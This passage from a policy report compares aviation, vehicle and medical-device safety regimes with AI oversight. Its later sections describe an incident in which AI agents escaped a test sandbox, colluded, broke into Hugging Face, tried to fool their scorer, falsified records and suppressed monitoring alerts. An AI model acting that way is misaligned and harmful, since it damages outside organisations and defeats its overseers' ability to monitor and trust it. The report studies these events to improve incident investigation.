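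For AI, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how an organisation will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but it leaves the methods to the applicant.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, owns its robotaxis and collects data from all of them, so it can monitor its fleet much as an airline does. In autumn 2025, it found that some of its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo described what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The table combines that report with the date of NHTSA's own investigation.

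| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives software first released on 20 August |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed its extended stop arm |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
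| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |

Two features had interacted badly. The software had long included a rule to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed the problem.

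Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to fix every affected car. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. No owner had to bring in a car, whereas pacemaker patients had to visit a clinic for their update.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count, which had reached 19 incidents by 24 November, according to an NHTSA email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). Narrowing the operating limits in this way requires no change to the driving software, so a company can do it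 while engineers are still looking for the cause.

The November update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The update had changed how the car's software ranks two goals, which does not address wrong answers from people. An STPA diagram of the whole service would have included the remote worker.

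In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed a defect) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and the first known event in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

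### What to measure in the hospital assistant

The hospital can compare this month's requests with those it used for testing. Engineers call a change in the requests *input drift*. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, or messages start to mention a drug launched last month, the test results cover less of the assistant's work. Drift is easy to measure because a program can count ages and drug names without checking whether any draft is right, but these counts therefore can't show whether the drafts have got worse.

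To find that out, pharmacists have to take a random sample of drafts and check each one against the full patient record.

The hospital can also count how often clinicians edit or reject a draft. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to stop and investigate. A fall may mean only that clinicians have stopped reading the drafts, so the hospital should also record how long each draft stays open and how many planted errors clinicians catch.

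An ordinary program compares each draft with the medication list, and the last measure is how often it blocks one. Like a steep approach that ends in a safe landing, a blocked draft harms nobody but shows the hospital what would have happened without the check. Several blocked drafts from one patient's account may indicate an attack, while a rise across all accounts suggests that the model has changed.

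Even with all four measures, the hospital can miss a lot of harm. A hard landing appears in the aircraft's data whether or not the pilots report it. But when a clinician approves a wrong dose, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct dose. The patient takes the tablets at home, feels dizzy two weeks later, and may go to a different hospital or attribute the dizziness to age.

Advice is harder still to follow up, because there may be no prescription to trace. If an assistant tells a patient that chest pain can wait until Monday, the log ends with that answer, whether the patient recovers or dies. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* contrasts accidents, which are usually obvious at once, with security breaches, which can continue unnoticed. Harm from text is more like a breach in this respect. To find it, the hospital would have to match drafts and advice with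 later blood tests and admissions, or contact patients to ask how they are.

### How soon reviewers notice a worse model

Suppose a group of hospitals now shares the assistant, which handles 50,000 requests a day. Clinicians still approve every draft, and pharmacists re-check a random 1%, or 500 a day. One draft in 10,000 is harmful, meaning it would injure the patient if nobody stopped it. Assume for now that the pharmacists recognise every harmful draft they see.

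The assistant then produces five harmful drafts a day, and the pharmacists meet

500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 a day,

or one every 20 days on average. Then an update raises the rate to five in 10,000. The assistant now produces 25 harmful drafts a day and the pharmacists meet 0.25 a day, so they find the first after about four days. By then there have been about 100.

Before the update, the model also produced about 100 harmful drafts for each one that reviewers found (five a day for 20 days). Reviewers who check 1% of drafts see about one in every 100 harmful drafts, however common those are, and a worse model produces 100 of them sooner.

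These are averages, and the pharmacists could take longer to find anything. There is about a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) that they have found nothing after 12 days, by which time the assistant has produced 300 harmful drafts.

The first harmful draft the pharmacists find after the update doesn't show that anything has changed, because they were already finding one every 20 days. Suppose the hospitals raise an alarm when the pharmacists find four within 20 days. At the old error rate, they would find that many by chance in only about 2% of 20-day periods. After the update, they find the fourth after 16 days on average, by which time the assistant has produced about 400 harmful drafts.

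In reality, pharmacists will miss some errors. If they recognise only half of the harmful drafts they check, the first find takes about eight days and comes after 200 harmful drafts. An update may also introduce a new kind of error that is harder to spot. If the pharmacists recognised every harmful draft before the update but only one in five afterwards, they would find

0.25 × 1/5 = 0.05 a day,

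exactly as many as before. The true rate would be five times as high, but the hospitals' chart would be flat. And if the pharmacists can't recognise the new error at all, checking more drafts won't help.

Checking 10% of drafts would reduce the number of harmful drafts written before the first is found to about ten. But at one minute per draft, this would take 83 hours of work a day instead of about eight. Releasing the update gradually would take less work. The hospitals could send 5% of requests to the new version and spend all 500 daily checks on it. Finding the first harmful draft would still take about four days, but the new version would have written only about five by then. The old version would go unchecked in the meantime, which is reasonable if its record is good.

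### Approving changes in advance

UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Carmakers must know which software each car runs and, before every update, work out whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If it does, they may need approval again before sending out the update. The car must verify that the update is genuine and have enough power to complete it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to another safe state.

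The United States has no such approval step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Waymo didn't need NHTSA's approval for either the release that caused the school bus problem or the fix. Prior approval would have slowed both, and it might not have caught the fault, which depended on how two features interacted in traffic.

The FDA can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, a power Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and what risks they could create. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

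For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The maker would release the new version only if it missed no more tumours than the old one on a set of test images. A version for children would fall outside a plan written for adults and need a new application. The plan also depends on good test images, because developers who see the results on the same images every year may gradually adapt the program to them.

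### When the model underneath changes

A plan like this depends on the manufacturer deciding what changes, but a supplier that builds the hospital assistant on a general-purpose model doesn't control changes to that model. The model's developer may update it several times a year, perhaps to make it better at programming, and often gives no notice of smaller changes. The developer can also alter the filters or hidden instructions around the model without changing the model's name. The supplier can't describe such changes to a regulator in advance because it doesn't know what they will be.

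Several developers offer dated versions of their models that they promise not to alter. A hospital that uses one gets a stable system until the developer retires that version, so it needs to know the retirement date early enough to test a replacement. It can ask for a contract that keeps both versions available for a period, and use that time to test the new one in shadow operations.

The hospital can also check for unannounced changes by sending the system the same 500 stored messages every night. If the drafts suddenly become longer or start to use different abbreviations, the system has probably changed. But this check can't show whether the new drafts are safe, because 500 messages are too few. If five in 10,000 drafts were harmful, the hospital would expect only 0.25 harmful drafts in a set of 500.

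A hospital that ran its own copy of a freely downloadable model would have full control over changes. But it would also have to find and fix the model's weaknesses itself, which few hospitals have the staff to do.

### Fast patches and slow approvals

Security engineers want to install patches as soon as they are ready, but safety engineers want to recheck a system after every change. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* finds this conflict even before release. Safety standards encourage developers to leave their development tools unchanged during a project, so the tools may go unpatched for several years and attackers can exploit them.

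The two groups can also disagree about what to do during an attack. A security team may isolate the affected computer, or switch it off and restore a backup. That can be dangerous if other equipment depends on the computer. Switching off the hospital assistant would stop an attacker from planting more instructions, but a patient about to run out of epilepsy medicine would then depend on someone handling the request manually.

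The industries have settled the conflict mostly by sorting changes according to what they could affect. The FDA doesn't usually need to review changes made only to strengthen a device's security. UN Regulation 156 requires new approval only for updates that affect approved functions. Aircraft designers keep flight-critical computers separate from systems that need frequent updates, so that a patch to the cabin network doesn't require the flight controls to be approved again.

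Sorting patches doesn't help when an urgent one affects a critical function. The paper's answer is defence in depth, which means overlapping protections. When either security or safety has to be compromised, engineers add another protection to compensate. If a patch has to wait for safety tests, the hospital can disconnect the device from the network in the meantime. If the patch can't wait, a protection that doesn't depend on the patched code can limit the damage from a bad patch.

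This sorting does not work inside a trained model. A programmer can often show that a patch to one part of a program does not affect another part, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input. A model retrained to ignore instructions in patients' messages might also ignore a real note about an allergy. The developer should first make a quick fix in the ordinary software around the model, such as by blocking the action that the attack exploits or sending certain requests straight to a clinician, and then retrain and retest the model at the slower pace that safety requires.

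### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing gradual release with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules for a company. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit.

In a Utah pilot that lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments, physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). For roughly the next 400 or 500 patients, they check each prescription after the system has issued it. After that, they check only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

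These are small samples. If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit is 0.6%. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could support a much stronger claim if the system got them right and the cases resembled those of real patients.

Acne is a sensible place to start, because the system may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin and patients can see whether these work. Patients also check in every week, which gives Nolla information about outcomes that its logs would otherwise lack.

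The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to have an effective plan for monitoring risks. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm caused by the system's output. All parties must sign any change to the agreed safety protocol. Whether this requirement covers a new version of the model depends on how precisely the protocol describes the old one. The requirement should cover new versions, because the first 100 patients provide little evidence about a version introduced for the 2,000th. The safest course would be to start again with full review for each new version.

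An earlier Utah pilot is more like the hospital assistant. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, also with three stages of review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state also receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot.

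The first five months of results support keeping that stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That leaves

0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065,

so in six or seven of every 100 cases, the system would have renewed a prescription against the physician's judgement. Not all of these would have harmed anyone, and physicians also disagree with each other. But under the third stage, most would have gone to a pharmacy without anyone checking. The sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviewing, so the state has begun an independent review.

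Utah also expects companies in such pilots to publish quarterly reports giving the current stage and the dates of any changes, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Patients can therefore find out how much checking their prescriptions receive.

### What recall means for an AI model

Most language models run on the developer's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can replace or withdraw such a model for everyone within hours, faster than Waymo updated its cars. But hospitals that use the model to handle 50,000 requests a day then need another way to handle them the same morning. Going back to the previous version is often the quickest solution, though it brings back any weaknesses that the update fixed.

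Drafts written by a faulty model can still cause harm after the model is withdrawn. When the pharmacists in the example find the first harmful draft after the update, there are about 99 others, and patients may already have medicines at home that were prescribed from some of them. If the fault has a clear pattern, such as one obsolete brand name, a program can search for the affected drafts, provided that the hospitals kept every message and recorded which version wrote each draft. If there is no pattern, someone has to reread all 200,000 drafts from the four days, which would take more than 3,300 hours at a minute each.

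Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can effectively recall published weights. The developer can delete its own copy, publish a corrected version and issue a warning, but it has no list of the people who need the warning. Others may have modified the model and published it under a new name, much as resellers sold the Contec patient monitor under other brands. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and someone who wants a dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old copy. Regulators cannot stop people from using copied files the way they can ground aircraft, which are registered and need airports.

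A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only over the internet for several months, and monitor it while the developer can still withdraw it. This would catch faults that ordinary users run into, though probably not those that appear only after someone has modified the model. A hospital that runs its own copy should make someone responsible for following the developer's announcements, because the developer may not know the hospital has the model.

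## Reporting and investigating incidents

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI assistant can protect its own patients, but other hospitals using the same assistant learn of the fault only if somebody tells them. The American aviation industry learned this on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

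### Four reporting systems

The table compares the system that the United States set up after the crash with three later ones.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Anything unsafe, including near misses | None, but 10 days to qualify for immunity |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in listed jobs, then their employers | Listed events that could endanger an aircraft, including near misses | 72 hours for the person, then 72 hours for the employer |
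| US order on automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes | 5 days if serious; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days for manufacturers (5 working days if urgent); 10 working days for hospitals |

The FAA helps pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. NASA explains that a neutral body can promise confidentiality and protection from punishment, which keeps the reports coming. The FAA adds a limited immunity, whose terms appear in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days faces no fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, pilots who turn out to be unqualified,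 or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details. They then remove all identifying information and destroy the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to those who can. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

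The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280, so most of the work is sorting reports. The totals do not measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report. Mechanics sent only 260 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, which may reflect their reporting habits as much as their error rate.

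The European Union makes reporting aviation incidents compulsory. After an employer receives a report that reveals a risk, it has 30 days to send the authority its first analysis and should normally finish within three months. National authorities share the reports through a European database, and independent investigators examine accidents and serious incidents. Employers may not punish honest mistakes, but this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Cyber incidents are now reported in the same way. *Update on Part-IS* (Schnyder, 2026) explains that Swiss organisations can use one message to notify both the aviation database and the national cybersecurity centre of a cyber incident that affects flight safety.

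Fear of punishment can keep many incidents from being reported. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark introduced a confidential, non-punitive system, and they filed 980 in the first year, presumably because they were reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more.

The American order on automated vehicles covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the version that took effect in June 2025, a crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep their descriptions of a crash confidential. The order does not cover near misses, so Waymo did not have to report the times its cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anybody.

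Crash figures from different companies are hard to compare. A company whose cars automatically send back data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so its cars may look more dangerous. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. The manufacturer investigates each event, and a report does not count as an admission that the device caused the harm. In 1986, GAO found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were even less likely to be reported. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. For about 20 years, the FDA let certain manufacturers file summary reports that did not appear in its main public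 database. It released about 5.7 million of these reports when it ended the practice in 2019.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told NHTSA about the crash promptly, but its first reports left out the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they tried to show a video, which a poor internet connection disrupted, and none of them mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees had already known about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California's vehicle department learned of the dragging from another government agency.

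The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which stopped the driverless service at once. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. These fines were trivial compared with the over $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

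The reporting rule did all it could, since NHTSA heard about the crash almost immediately. But a short deadline does not help if the only detailed account comes from a company with a reason to leave out details. Regulators needed their own access to the video and the car's data.

### What AI developers must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident. Until they have informed the authority, they may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical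 devices.

Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it has led to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hospital assistant drafts a fatal dose and the pharmacist catches it, Article 73 requires no report. The EU's older medical device law also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, so if the assistant counts as a medical device, its supplier may have to report the near miss.

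Since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

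1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helped to make a weapon, acted criminally without human oversight or escaped control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
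4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

Only the fourth can be a near miss. The theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported unless someone gets hurt. The law also excludes ordinary accidents, so a patient's death from a wrong dose would not normally count.

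Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50. The reports are exempt from public records law, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year. This confidentiality protects companies that report, but other developers may need the warning much sooner, since the two crews near Dulles made the same mistake only six weeks apart.

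ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original text covered events that had hurt nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they gave clear evidence of greater risk. The governor signed the law after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, so it probably has similar gaps. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar framework. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would also allow 72 hours, and *Congress moves at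 tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

Anyone can report to a voluntary database. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news stories. It accepts near misses in principle, but journalists rarely hear about them, for example when a pharmacist catches an error in a draft or a model misbehaves inside the company that developed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

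In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. By the time OpenAI noticed, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

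OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out the first and third kinds of incident, and the damage was not catastrophic. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is less clear from the law's text, which excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, because OpenAI was running a test of hacking.

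Investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The fourth definition might cover this if the automated scorer that the falsified records were meant to fool counts as monitoring, and if the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the findings came out 16 days after the hearing, and a company has to decide whether an incident is reportable before outsiders have examined it.

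#### What METR found

METR, the evaluation group, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, one at OpenAI's request.

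METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

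OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to find the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack. The agents were also trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

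#### What METR could not establish

The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions. METR did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had been setting up since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own computers after the investigation period ended on 13 July. It also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company responded, or how training had produced the behaviour. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the report, but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

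Another problem was that METR had about 1,300 records, most of them far too long for a person to read, so it relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR saw no sign of deception in the analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

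OpenAI's cooperation improved the report. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records that it had selected itself, then provided a much fuller set of 1,196 after METR pointed out the gaps. But the investigators depended on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-accident investigators don't need an invitation, so they have less reason to worry about this.

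#### The lawsuit

Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General) describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges the company endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and misled people about the models' safety. He wants a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, make it change its practices and take away any profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

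OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the state's claims. Unlike METR, California can use the lawsuit to demand evidence of what OpenAI knew and when.

### An accident board for AI

After an American air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause. It can compel people to hand over evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or write the rules. The aircraft's manufacturer usually supplies technical staff, who work under the board's direction. The NTSB then publishes its findings and recommends changes, so that all airlines can learn from the crash.

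The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that AI companies log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This arrangement is looser than a public board and would be easier to start, but a company that feared the findings could still refuse to take part.

AI developers could object that investigators would expose their trade secrets. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR was satisfied that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But anyone trying to explain the model's behavior would start with its training. The NTSB already handles confidential designs from competing manufacturers, and an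 AI board could likewise read such material without publishing it, so the objection justifies limiting only what the board publishes.

A board would also find it hard to decide what to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major companies, and a hospital assistant could produce several wrong drafts a day. No board could investigate them all. Aviation deals with this by collecting many reports and investigating very few of them.

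For AI, whether an incident gets a full investigation could depend on what the system did, even if nobody was hurt. For example, a developer might have to report every time its system entered another organisation's computers without permission. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in on the day OpenAI discovered it. It would also have covered the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards, none of which triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Less serious events could go to a confidential reporting system like NASA's.

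Liability is the most serious difficulty. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own published finding that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies' lawyers will probably now advise them to publish less. In July, KQED found only two leading developers that had disclosed a model's escape, but others may have had escapes that they did not disclose. OpenAI's disclosures are also incomplete. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked the company to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website.

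The immunity that pilots receive would be too generous for a company. It covers honest mistakes by individuals and excludes accidents, and it would be hard to justify sparing a developer whose agents had broken into another firm. Two narrower protections seem more suitable. American courts cannot use the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages. A hospital's report to the FDA is inadmissible in private lawsuits unless the hospital knew it was false. Similar rules for AI would let Hugging Face seek compensation using its own evidence, while the developer's report to the board stayed out of court. A developer that lied or left out something important, as Cruise did, would lose the protection.

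On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53. If legislators widen the duty to report without limiting how courts can use the reports, companies will probably write them with a lawsuit in mind.

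## Whether these regimes have reduced harm

Airline passengers are about 39 times safer than they were around 1970, after half a century of close regulation. Better aircraft account for much of the improvement, and nobody has cleanly measured what caused the rest. There is less evidence that regulation has reduced harm from cars and medical devices, and almost none that cybersecurity rules have prevented injuries.

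### The airline record

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures airline safety by the chance that someone who boards a flight will die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures from his paper with Jan Reig Torra. The figures include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
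| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

ICAO's latest official figures, published in July 2026, are close to those in the last row. Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers in 2025, and 78 people died for every billion carried, or one in 12.8 million, up from 65 per billion in 2024. A single crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, so one year's rate is a poor guide to the trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, instead compares five-year periods, and counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

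### How much is due to better aircraft

Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB all helped, but his paper does not test these explanations. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations, supports the technology explanation. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets, which introduced electronic displays and terrain warnings, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. Fourth-generation jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, had 0.04.

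Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. The comparison also leaves out the deadliest crash of 2025, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing 787, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Richer airlines may also both buy newer aircraft and train their pilots better. Still, a difference of more than three to one between jets flying in the same years is hard to explain without the technology.

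People have also become more likely to survive a crash. An FAA study of 1,036 accidents between 1968 and 2007 found that a growing share were survivable and that more of the people in them lived. Stronger seats and less flammable cabins, which the FAA required in the 1980s, probably contributed.

Ground-proximity warnings show why technology and regulation are hard to separate. After TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the FAA made airlines install them. Decades later, airlines' shared safety data showed that the modern version sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore it. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), an industry-government team traced the causes, and reports of false alarms then fell. The safety benefit of the device therefore depended on the FAA's requirement and later monitoring as well as on the engineering.

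Differences between countries provide further evidence. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy jets from the same few manufacturers. Oversight probably explains part of the gap, but so do older aircraft, poorer airports and greater use of propeller aircraft. In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for the others. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so the difference can't all be attributed to the audit.

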